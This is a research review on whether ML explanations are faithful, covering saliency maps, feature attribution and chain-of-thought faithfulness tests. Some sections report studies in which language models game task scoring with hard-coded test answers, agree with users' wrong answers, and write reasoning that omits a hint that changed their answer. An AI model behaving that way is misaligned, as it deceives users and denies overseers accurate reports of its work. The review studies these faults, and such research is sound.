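Models can also differ in their reasons when banks and hospitals retrain them. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study strongly correlated features, such as a loan applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio. Training the same kind of model on the same data with a different random seed can change which of the two it relies on more. They prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, identical for all the models and without ties. If one model relies more on income and another more on the debt ratio, any single ranking is false for one of them. When the features are interchangeable, a fixed ranking matches the models at most half the time.

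The proof is four lines long because one fixed answer cannot match two conflicting facts. The result matters because such conflicts are common. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging importance scores over at least 25 retrained models, which brings the rate of reversals below 1% and gives interchangeable features a tie. The averaged scores are a sound description of what this kind of model tends to learn. But an applicant whom one particular model rejected wants to know what that model used, and the tie may misrepresent that.

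Making explanations stable across small input changes can have a similar drawback. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, add a penalty that moves credit away from features with noisy measurements. In one example, an uncertain reading of a wine's alcohol content cuts the credit for alcohol from 2.5 to 1.3, and other features receive some of the difference. They point out that if the penalty applies only to the explanation, noise may still affect the underlying model, so the explanation can fail to match the model's behavior.

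They nevertheless report better faithfulness, mostly where the original explanation was poor. Their measure compares the explanation's prediction for a noisy input with the model's output for the clean one, so an explanation can score better by ignoring noise even if the model does not. This is a reasonable test of whether the explanation helps someone with unreliable measurements, but it cannot show that the explanation became more faithful to the model's behaviour on the noisy input.

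### Whether a task loss or an anchor excludes false explanations

Defenders of consistency training can reply, as Pres and colleagues do, that the task loss rules out trivial solutions. They can also add an anchor, a further objective that ties the explanation to the output.

For one common kind of saliency map, the task loss does not exclude even a constant explanation. A classifier computes a raw score fⱼ for each class j, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g(x) to every raw score. It cancels in the probabilities:

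$$\frac{e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{f_j(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

Adding the same function g(x) to every raw score leaves the predictions and the task loss unchanged, but it changes the gradient of each score by ∇g. Any differentiable g will do. If g(x) = c·x − fᵢ(x) for some fixed pattern c, the new raw score for class i is c·x, so its gradient map is c for every image. If c is symmetric, the map also passes a flip test. Subtracting the largest raw score instead of fᵢ does the same for whichever class the model predicts. Grad-CAM has this weakness too. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a network altered so that its Grad-CAM maps change radically but its probabilities stay the same.

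Maps computed from the probabilities or the loss avoid this particular problem, since those quantities don't change. Ordinary training may also never find such solutions. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves ask why the gradients of standard networks look meaningful when they could be arbitrary.

There is some evidence that training with a consistency penalty doesn't produce trivial explanations. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained small networks on tabular data with a task loss and a penalty for disagreement between two explanation methods. The penalty compares methods on the same input rather than one method across inputs, but the worry about trivial solutions is the same. On housing data, agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, two methods the penalty did not cover, rose from 56% to 79%.

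To check that the explanations were still informative, they added random features that could not help with the prediction. On electricity data, the share of LIME explanations with a random feature in the top five fell from 11.8% to 9.1%. For SmoothGrad on bank marketing data, the share fell from 43.1% to less than 1%. Choosing features at random would have put a random feature in the top five more than 98% of the time.

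This is good evidence against the constant explanation, but much weaker evidence of faithfulness. An explanation can avoid the random features and still give the useful ones the wrong weights, as when the reports centre on 0.7. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not make a model more interpretable. The penalty also made their networks closer to linear, so some of the improvement may come from a change in the model.

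Anchors can also fail. A natural anchor is to require that the features an explanation selects are enough to predict the answer. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, examined methods that apply this requirement by training two networks together. A selector chooses the important features, and a predictor predicts the answer from those features alone. When one such method, L2X, could select only one pixel from each handwritten digit, its predictor still identified 96% of the digits.

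One pixel's brightness can't identify a handwritten digit. The selector had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel, for instance by picking one position for every 3 and another for every 7. The selected pixel therefore predicts the answer very well without being the reason for it. A selector that consistently used such a code would also be stable under small amounts of noise, because the digit, and therefore the pixel, would stay the same. It would satisfy both the anchor and a consistency constraint.

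The same training can hide features that every prediction depends on. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. A heart scan is the best predictor if a blood test for heart damage is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be better if the blood test is normal. A selector can use the blood test to pick either the scan or the X-ray, and the predictor can infer the test result from that choice, so the blood test never appears in the explanation.

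Their remedy is to judge the selected features with a separate network, trained on randomly chosen subsets of features. Because the choice of pixel during training has nothing to do with the digit, the network cannot learn the code. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, later derived the exact conditions under which a selection cannot pass on hidden information, showed that existing methods did not meet them, and built one that does.

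## The case that the constraint changes the model, not the explanation

A gradient map has no weights of its own, so training can make it more stable only by changing the model it describes. A third position therefore holds that a gain in stability after training is mainly evidence about the model. The map may be just as faithful as before, while the model has become easier to explain.

*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bank customer whose loan application a model has rejected. The model's score has many kinks and abrupt changes, so a straight-line explanation of the rejection fits poorly and shifts when the customer's details change slightly. The paper proposes training the model with an added penalty. One version penalizes changes in the model's output between each training example and nearby points.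 This penalty doesn't involve explanations, but it made saliency maps of handwritten digits more stable by orders of magnitude. Another version fits a straight line to the outputs around each example and penalizes the misfit. It made local explanations at least 25% more faithful on seven regression datasets and a medical one, and it slightly raised accuracy. The gains in faithfulness are real, but they came from changing the model so that straight lines describe it better.

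### Stability from the model and stability from smoothing

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that a model's robustness to small, possibly malicious, changes in the input determines how robust its explanations are. A robust model therefore already has robust explanations. For a model that is not robust, they prove that combining it with a kernel (in practice, averaging over nearby inputs) makes its explanations strictly more robust. But they argue that an explanation method may become less faithful as it becomes more robust, whatever the model, and they prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad. Tests on six explanation methods and four network architectures supported the theory.

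For a plain gradient map, it is easy to see why the model sets the limit. If the gradient of f changes by at most β per unit of distance, then for any inputs x and y

$$\|\nabla f(y)-\nabla f(x)\|\le \beta\,\|y-x\|$$

The number β is a property of the model. With β at 0.5, the maps of two inputs 0.1 apart cannot differ by more than 0.05. Knowing only that the output changes by at most L per unit of distance is much less useful, because every gradient then has length at most L, but two gradients can still differ by 2L however close the inputs are. This may partly explain why training a network to resist malicious changes to its inputs doesn't reliably make its explanations more stable. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* reports that such networks had more robust attributions on smaller datasets, but that the advantage disappeared on larger ones.

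Smoothing works on the same quantity. Define the smoothed model as the average output over noisy copies of the input, where z is standard normal noise and σ sets its size:

$$f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\sigma z)\big],\qquad \nabla f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\sigma z)\big]$$

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand expression, so apart from sampling error it is the exact gradient of the smoothed model. The gradient of f_σ changes by at most about 0.8L/σ per unit of distance, so doubling σ halves the bound.

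A one-dimensional example shows the drawback. The function f(x) = max(0, x), called a ReLU, is a simple unit from which many networks are built. Its slope is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. Smoothing replaces the slope with Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares the points −0.1 and 0.1.

| Noise σ | Slope reported at −0.1 | Slope reported at 0.1 | Difference between them | Error at each point | Smoothed model's output at −0.1 |
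|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

Here the trade-off is exact, because the difference always equals 1 minus twice the error for small changes in x. For a change large enough to cross the kink, an intermediate slope may predict better, as in Yeh and colleagues' two-feature example.

The last column shows what happens if we replace the original model with the smoothed one instead of accepting the error. A slope of 0.46 at −0.1 is then exactly right, but the output there changes from 0 to 0.35. The steadier explanation is faithful to a different function, as it was when averaging restored a symmetry.

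Other work on smoothing suggests the same. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) relates SmoothGrad to smoothing the network itself. Its theorem covers only one-layer networks, but the two procedures also gave visually similar maps in deeper ones. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, 2025) describes smoothing after training as explaining a smooth surrogate, with less faithfulness to the original network.

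*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) is more favourable to smoothing. Its method, MeTFA, slightly lowered some explanation methods' scores on standard faithfulness tests for images, but significantly raised their scores on the paper's own robust versions of those tests. The paper suggests that unsmoothed maps overfit fragile features, and that this raises their scores on the standard tests. But if a network uses those features, a smoothed map that leaves them out is less faithful.

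### Training for stable rankings

*Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents R2ET, a training method that targets the part of an explanation people see, usually the few highest-scoring features. The overall distance between two maps can be misleading about whether they share these features. In one example, a map closer to the original kept only 67% of the original's top three features, while a more distant map kept them all.

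They start from the gap between the gradient scores of two features, h(x, i, j) = Iᵢ(x) − Iⱼ(x). A feature in the top k loses its place when its gap to some lower feature falls below zero. The average gap over the neighbourhood of an input, which they call thickness, is expensive to compute during training. R2ET uses a cheaper substitute:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[L_{\text{cls}}-\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}h(x,i,j)+\lambda_2\|H(x)\|\Big]$$

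L_cls is the ordinary classification loss, w is the model's weights, and n is the number of features. The middle term widens the gaps between the top k features and the rest. H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives, so the last term stops the gradient from changing quickly, as a small β does in the bound for gradient maps.

Both terms help because a ranking can flip only if the scores move further than the gap between them. Chen and colleagues prove that no ranking changes as long as the input moves by less than the smallest value of

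$$\frac{h(x,i,j)}{\max_{x'}\|H_i(x')-H_j(x')\|}$$

over all pairs of features, where Hᵢ is the rate of change of feature i's score. If the gap is 0.2 and the two scores can drift apart at a rate of at most 4, the pair keeps its order for any move shorter than 0.05.

They then attacked the trained networks' explanations with small input changes designed to push top features out of the ranking without changing the prediction. On handwritten digits, the share of the top 50 features that survived rose from 59.0% with ordinary training to 85.7% with R2ET. On brain-network data from a study of ADHD, it rose from 45.5% to 71.6%. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the best version of R2ET preserved 95.3% of top features, less than the 99.5% preserved by replacing the ReLU units with rounded ones. Prediction quality stayed close to that of the ordinary networks throughout.

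Some of the stability carried over to explanation methods not used in training, as one would expect if the network itself had changed. On the digits, R2ET raised the survival rate from 67.9% to 88.5% for SmoothGrad and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Integrated Gradients. On the Adult income data, however, Integrated Gradients kept 71.8% of the top features with ordinary training and 54.0% with R2ET, an exception to Chen and colleagues' claim that R2ET and its variants do best whichever explanation method is used.

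R2ET's explanations are reported to be faithful on three standard measures, but that can only mean faithful to the retrained network. The method has no independent standard for which features should rank highest, and each training step is meant to preserve the ranking from the step before. If a network had already begun to rank a hospital's token above the lungs, R2ET could fix the token more firmly at the top. The map would then be stable and correct, since the network would depend on the token, but a doctor would have a worse classifier.

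### What stability tests measure

If the model determines how stable its explanations can be, a stability score partly measures the model. This is the main criticism that *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh et al., 2025) makes of the usual tests, which look for an input close to the original that has a very different explanation. These tests assume that the model treats inputs as similar when they look similar to people or have similar pixel values. When Kiourti and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel of an image, the network misclassified about half of the copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%, although the copies still resembled the original. An explanation that changed across those copies might have reflected a real change in the network's behavior.

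They propose to count two inputs as similar only if the model's output is similar too. For an input x with predicted class y, the similar inputs are those in the set

$$S=\{\tilde x:\;|F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta,\;\;\|\tilde x-x\|\le\rho\}$$

where F_y is the raw score for the predicted class. Their robustness measure is the average distance between the explanation of x and the explanations of inputs drawn from S. To find such inputs they train an image generator for each original, with a penalty that keeps the raw scores close.

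This avoids unfairly penalizing an explanation method when the prediction itself has changed, but it doesn't completely separate the method from the model. In the ReLU example, the outputs at −0.1 and 0.1 are 0 and 0.1. With δ at 0.1 and ρ at 0.2, the two points count as similar, yet the correct slopes are 0 and 1, so an exact gradient would score badly. Kiourti and colleagues also choose a high δ in their experiments to cover as many similar images as possible, which allows more such cases.

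### Consistency training on models with known faults

In image classifiers, the changes to the model can be subtle. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) looked for larger changes in language models. They gave models a known fault, trained them to be more consistent, and measured how often the fault appeared before and after that training, but did not score explanations.

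They used seven open-weight models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned copies of each to have one of four faults:

- Reward hacking means gaming the way a task is scored, for example by writing code that returns the expected answers to known test cases.
- Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows training on something narrow, in this case risky financial advice.
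- The spurious correlation was a habit of rating restaurant reviews as positive when they mentioned ambiance.
- Sycophancy meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors. The training examples, about 20 of them, contained only users who were right.

Five of the seven consistency methods have the faulty model write its own training labels. One keeps whichever of three answers the model assigns the highest probability, and another uses a separate ranking model to choose between answers produced in different ways. A third keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format. A fourth has the model improve its draft, and a fifth has it score the draft. The other two methods, BCT and ACT, are regularization methods. BCT trains the model to answer a prompt containing a cue as it would without the cue, and ACT does the same for the model's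 internal activations. Africa and Mani count 602 runs in all, but their tables add up to 682 because the tables list 80 runs for each regularization method, while the text counts 80 for the two combined.

Their theory covers methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. If Y is a single answer and Y* the best-scoring of k independent answers, with top score S₍ₖ₎, then

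$$P(Y^*\text{ is faulty})=\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S_{(k)})\big]$$

The top score among several answers tends to be higher than the score of a single answer. So if η never falls as the score rises, picking the top-scoring answer from more candidates cannot make faulty labels less common. If η never rises with the score, picking from more candidates cannot make them more common.

Suppose that half of all answers score high and half score low, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones are faulty. A single answer is then faulty half the time. With three candidates, at least one scores high with probability 7/8, so the highest-scoring one is faulty 57.5% of the time. Adding more candidates raises this rate toward 60% but never past it. If η is flat, so that high- and low-scoring answers are faulty equally often, selection doesn't change the fault rate.

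In most of their tests, η varied by less than 10 percentage points between low and high scores, but the faults still changed, sometimes by a lot. The table gives the share of all runs in which each fault became rarer, and the average percentage-point change in its rate for models of up to 20 billion parameters.

| Fault | Runs in which it became rarer | Five labelling methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
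| Reward hacking | 63% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The rise in sycophancy with ACT is well supported, since sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs. With BCT it fell in 7 of 20, which could be due to chance.

The large drops in reward hacking may have occurred because the models lost general ability, including the ability to cheat. In an appendix table, the average MMLU score is 0.28 after ACT and 0.26 after BCT, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among the four options. After the labelling methods it is about 0.52. Some of the tests also count a cheat only if the answer contains specific content, such as a leaked password, which a weakened model may fail to produce. The size of the loss is uncertain, though, because a breakdown by model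 in the same appendix does not match these averages.

### Where the changes come from

To test whether consistency was responsible, Africa and Mani added a control in which they fine-tuned each faulty model on its own most likely answer to each prompt, with no scoring or comparison. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and emergent misalignment by 0.8, similar to the results of the labelling methods. A good part of the improvement therefore seems to come from training a model on its own output, whether or not anyone checks that output for consistency.

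Sycophancy, by contrast, fell by 0.7 points in the control, and Africa and Mani conclude that the scoring and selection steps cause the increase seen with the five methods. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that η is nearly flat, which gives selection little basis for choosing. The method with the largest increase, 7.8 points, asks the model to improve a draft and involves no selection, so rewriting may matter more. Only one of the five methods differed significantly from the control on sycophancy. Most of the others also sampled their answers more randomly than the control did, which could account for some of the gap.

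They hypothesise more broadly that consistency training removes brittle faults and strengthens stable ones. Sycophancy is one simple policy, agreeing with the user, that works for any prompt, whereas reward hacking takes a different form in each task. As evidence, they compared an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model on the same prompts, and found that the models' answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than one model under different conditions. The results at 70 billion parameters fit the hypothesis if larger models cheat more coherently, as Africa and Mani suggest. At that size, the labelling methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Each run used a single random seed.

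The effect also depends on the starting model. On the plain version of Llama-3.1-8B, the labelling methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points. On the instruction-tuned version, which had already been trained further on human feedback, they lowered it by 0.2 points. The two versions differed in this way only on sycophancy, and reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both. Africa and Mani advise developers to deal with sycophancy before consistency training and to test for faults again afterwards.

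Africa and Mani explain the conflict with earlier research in a similar way. Irpan and colleagues, who introduced ACT, had found that consistency training reduced sycophancy. They started from ordinary models, whose answers to prompts without a cue were usually sound, so training the models to give the same answers when a cue was present spread good behaviour. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, and they say that the answers used as targets were often sycophantic too. This explanation is convincing in general, because a method that copies a model's own behaviour can only be as good as that behaviour. It fits their own test less well, because their example of a prompt without a cue only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and offers no opinion for the model to agree with.

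Of the four faults, the spurious correlation is most like the pneumonia classifier's dependence on a hospital token, and consistency training had no systematic effect on it. A plausible reason, for the labelling methods, is that they compare answers to different prompts about the same review. Those prompts all contain the misleading word, just as shifted copies of a scan all contain the token.

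## Whether faithfulness tests measure more than consistency

To find out whether a consistency constraint has made explanations more faithful, researchers need a test that explanations can't pass just by being consistent. They usually test heat maps by removing parts of the image and measuring how the model's output changes, and written reasoning by altering the prompt or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. The image tests measure more than consistency, but their results depend heavily on how the parts are removed. There is a more basic objection to the tests of written reasoning, that they only compare a model's outputs with one another.

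### Removing parts of an image

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two most popular tests, deletion and insertion. They wanted to avoid judging maps by localization, which penalizes a map for correctly marking evidence outside the expected region. Deletion works like this:

1. Rank the pixels or regions of the image by their scores in the heat map.
2. Remove the highest-ranked ones, for example by painting them grey, and record the probability that the model now gives to its original answer.
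3. Repeat until nothing of the image is left.
4. Plot the probability against the share of the image removed, and measure the area under the curve.

A small area is good, because it means that the map quickly found what the model depended on. Suppose an image has four regions and the class probability starts at 0.9. Removing the regions in one map's order lowers it to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With straight lines between the points, the area is

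$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{0.9}{2}+0.5+0.2+0.1+\frac{0.1}{2}\right)=0.325$$

A second map ranks the regions in the opposite order. The probability then starts at 0.9, stays there for one step, and falls to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The area is 0.70, so the first map is much better.

Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked regions first, so a larger area is better. If both tests use the same blank, inserting regions in one order produces the same images as deleting them in the opposite order. The first map therefore scores 0.70 on insertion and the second 0.325, so the first map does better on both tests.

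Deletion and insertion tests don't always agree. Suppose a classifier gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.9 when the frame or both wheels are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. One map ranks the left wheel first, then the frame, the right wheel and the background. Another ranks the frame first, then the background, the left wheel and the right wheel. The first map scores 0.40 on deletion and 0.60 on insertion, and the second scores 0.60 and 0.80. The first map is better on deletion, where lower scores are better, because removing its top two regions leaves neither the frame nor both wheels. The second is better on insertion, where higher scores are better, because it ranks the frame first and the frame is enough on its own. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* shows that the corresponding tests for text, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can conflict in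 the same way.

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, remove whole regions because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so losing one should hardly matter. A segmentation program first divides the image into coherent patches. The test averages the map's scores within each patch, then replaces the patches with the dataset's mean colour, starting with the highest-scoring. It plots the class score as a fraction of its original value as patches are replaced, and measures the area above the curve, so higher is better. If the four regions above were patches, the two maps would score 0.64 and 0.22. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that a method that finds a few very influential pixels may do well on deletion and poorly on region removal, while one that finds the right regions may do the reverse.

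Stability alone does not earn a high score on any of these tests. If a classifier uses the hospital token, the invented map that always outlines the lungs would fail all three, no matter how well it moved with the scan, because removing the lungs would leave the classifier's output high.

However, a map can also score well without using the model, as Rieger and Hansen's edge detector did when it beat LIME. On a network that classifies skin diseases, the edge detector scored 30.3, above the plain gradient (25.7) and Integrated Gradients (29.2). Removing patches at random scored 19.2, and the best method scored 35.3. The edges probably overlapped with the regions the network used. A good score shows that the marked regions mattered for these images, but the same method may not score well on a network that uses something else.

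### What replaces the removed parts

Covering part of an image with a grey patch removes information but also adds a grey shape. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a picture on a plain background for a balloon, so they start the insertion test from a blurred image. For the deletion test they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained from its surroundings.

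The choice of replacement, called the baseline, can determine which map scores best. For the linear model f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), setting the first feature to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting the second to zero lowers it by 5, so the second looks more important. But the same amount of noise changes the output three times as much when added to the first feature as when added to the second. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that for linear models, a zero baseline makes the gradient multiplied by the input optimal for deletion, while uniform noise makes the plain gradient optimal. Both maps describe the model correctly, but gradient times input gives each feature's contribution compared with zero, while the plain gradient gives the model's sensitivity to that feature.

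The same thing happens in large networks. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the deletion ranking changed greatly with the baseline. The insertion ranking was much steadier across 11 baselines, but worryingly, they attribute this to 80% of the insertion score coming from images that looked very unnatural to the network. The test therefore mostly rewarded maps that quickly made the picture look normal again. For deletion, 80% of the score came from images that still looked fairly natural.

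No existing baseline in the tests both removed the information and kept the image natural. With most of them, the network still confidently named a class when the whole image consisted of the baseline. The proposed alternative, an image generated for each network so that its second-to-last layer is zero, improves the trade-off between removing information and keeping the image natural.

The baseline also affects whether a test detects a difference. Rieger and Hansen compared plain gradient maps with random removal on 40 images. The difference was statistically significant with the mean colour as the replacement (p = 0.0000036) but not with black (p = 0.12). Their table contradicts their statement that every test reached p < 0.05.

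A test called ROAR addresses the problem of unnatural inputs by removing the top-ranked pixels from every training image and training a new network on the result, so the gaps are familiar to it. But the new network can learn to use evidence that the old one ignored. If the token and the lungs both predict pneumonia, a network retrained without the token may switch to the lungs and do nearly as well. ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Rieger and Hansen estimated that using it for their comparison would have taken 241 days on eight processors.

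These problems matter for consistency training because it can change the shape of the maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out ones do better on insertion, so a change in shape alone could improve one score and worsen the other. In Akter and colleagues' brain-scan experiment, the consistency-trained model did better on insertion and the ordinary one did better on deletion. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes a deliberately wrong map called Fake-CAM that can beat leading methods on existing tests. A gain on one removal test is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, though agreement across several tests and baselines is stronger evidence.

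### Tests of written reasoning

Researchers can't test a chain-of-thought by removing pixels, so they intervene on the prompt, the reasoning text or the model's weights. Lanham and colleagues devised the four tests that alter the reasoning text.

| Test | What the experimenter changes | What counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Cue mention | Adds a hint to the prompt | The text acknowledges a hint that changed the answer |
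| Truncation | Cuts the chain-of-thought short | The answer changes |
| Added mistake | Puts an error into one step and lets the model write the rest | The answer changes |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the first part and lets the model write the rest | The answer stays the same |
| Filler | Replaces the whole text with dots | The answer changes |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to forget the content of one step | The answer changes |

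In their version of the cue-mention test, Zaman and Srivastava first ask the model a multiple-choice question without a hint. They then ask it again with an added line saying that a Stanford professor favours one of the other options, picked at random. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's option. A second language model judges whether the chain-of-thought says that the hint influenced the answer. A mention of the hint isn't enough, because the chain-of-thought may mention it only to reject it.

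The judging is a weak point. Their judge agreed with human labels on 80 of 100 cases, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

The tests that alter the text need less judgement because they measure only whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same when dots replace the whole chain-of-thought, the model can produce it without the text. If a paraphrase changes the answer, that suggests the exact wording carried information beyond its meaning. But a model may be able to answer an easy question without any working and still write correct working, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the text is false.

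### The self-consistency objection

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests do not measure faithfulness. A faithful explanation must match the process inside the model, and the tests only check whether outputs are consistent with each other after an edit. A model could pass even if every explanation was false, because it might produce its answers and explanations by separate processes that happen to agree. It could also use the same parameters for both and still contradict itself. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and that researchers should stop calling these tests measures of faithfulness.

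Parcalabescu and Frank's strongest evidence comes from running the tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the old model GPT-2 scored 100% on cue mention and paraphrase and 0% on truncation, filler and added mistakes. GPT-2 hardly reacts to edits, so it passes tests that count an unchanged answer as faithful, including their version of cue mention, and fails those that require the answer to change. Better models also got conflicting results. On the same task, Llama 2 7B scored 1% on cue mention and 65% on a test that inserts words into the question and checks whether the explanation mentions them.

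Their own measure, CC-SHAP, needs no edits to the prompt's meaning. It asks whether the same parts of the input drive the answer and the explanation. The Shapley value φ of an input token is its average effect on the probability of an output token, taken over many subsets of the other input tokens. For input token j and output token t, the calculation is

$$r_j^t=\frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i|\phi_i^t|},\qquad c_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} r_j^t,\qquad \text{CC-SHAP}=\cos\big(c^{\,\text{answer}},\,c^{\,\text{explanation}}\big)$$

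The first step turns the effects into shares, the second averages them over the T output tokens, and the third compares the answer's shares with the explanation's. Suppose the hint, the question and the options have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the answer, but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the explanation. The score is then 0.46, while a perfect match would score 1. In the experiments, average scores were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2. They were usually higher for chat models than for base models, except among the Falcon models.

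CC-SHAP scores each explanation without a judge, but it doesn't account for what the explanation says. The sentence "I ignored the professor's hint" depends heavily on the hint, so it could match an answer that also depended on the hint and get a high score despite being false. Parcalabescu and Frank themselves class CC-SHAP as a self-consistency measure, though one that is a step closer to the model's workings.

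### Interventions as causal evidence

The objection is right that a test of outputs cannot reveal the whole computation, but the cue-mention test can identify one influence on the answer independently of the model's explanation. The experimenter adds a hint and keeps everything else the same. If the model picks its words without randomness, a switch to the hinted answer must be due to the hint. The test then compares the explanation with that known influence, which is the comparison faithfulness requires, though it covers only that one influence.

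The filler test gives a different kind of causal evidence by showing that the text affected the answer, but it doesn't check whether the text is true. A model could rely on a chain-of-thought that gives misleading reasons, and its answer would still change if the text were removed.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the two routes that matter here. The prompt can influence the answer through the chain-of-thought, or directly, bypassing it. Zaman and Srivastava separate the routes with causal mediation analysis. Let x be the question and x_h the question with a hint, and let c and c_h be the chains of thought that the model writes for each. If p_h is the probability of the hinted answer, the direct and indirect effects are

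$$\text{NDE}=\mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)\big],\qquad \text{NIE}=\mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\big]$$

Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 0.1. Adding the hint but keeping the old text raises it to 0.3, so the direct effect is 0.2. Keeping the old question but swapping in the new text raises it from 0.1 to 0.5, so the indirect effect is 0.4.

They did this for chains of thought that never mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three of their smaller models on all three sets of questions, so the text carried some of the hint's influence and wasn't merely a justification added afterwards. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger.

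This is good evidence that the text was part of the process, but not that the text describes the process well. In some of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the hint led the model to write false steps. In another, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that must be kept clear. Such an argument can push the model towards the hinted answer without showing the reader why the model made the argument.

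*CASE* (2026) uses a related pair of tests. The first changes the reasoning while the question stays fixed, and a faithful model should change its answer. The second changes the question while the reasoning stays fixed, and the answer should stay the same. The second requirement is debatable, because a model might reasonably change its answer when the reasoning no longer fits the question.

Unlearning comes closest to meeting Parcalabescu and Frank's demand because it changes the model's weights. However, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* that it can only examine knowledge that the chain-of-thought expresses. It therefore can't test a hint that the text leaves out.

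### Failing one test and passing another

In December 2025, Zaman and Srivastava ran the filler and unlearning tests on chains of thought that had failed the cue-mention test. The table pools their counts for the professor hint across three sets of multi-step reasoning questions.

| Model | Failed cue mention, of answers that switched | Of these, passed filler | Of these, passed unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
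| Gemma 3 4B | 1,497 of 1,821 (82%) | 565 of 1,497 (38%) | 264 of 985 (27%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 280 of 287 (98%) | 89 of 280 (32%) | 133 of 173 (77%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 643 of 676 (95%) | 53 of 118 (45%) | 49 of 58 (84%) |

The last two columns have smaller totals where a test could not use every case. Most of Llama 3 8B's failures were empty or broken texts, which report neither the hint nor anything else. The unlearning test also requires the model to give the same answer with and without its chain-of-thought.

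The results varied widely by question set and hint. On StrategyQA, none of Gemma's 83 failures with the professor hint passed either of the other tests. For the larger Qwen 3 32B, 72% of failures on one set passed the filler test when black squares marked the suggested answer, but none of its 160 usable failures on StrategyQA passed it when the hint was in the metadata. Limiting the analysis to texts that contained no words from the hint gave similar results, so the weak judge does not explain the disagreement.

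These passing results support Zaman and Srivastava's view that omitting a hint doesn't prove an explanation unfaithful. The failed test still counts, however, because an explanation can affect the model's answer and still omit the hint.

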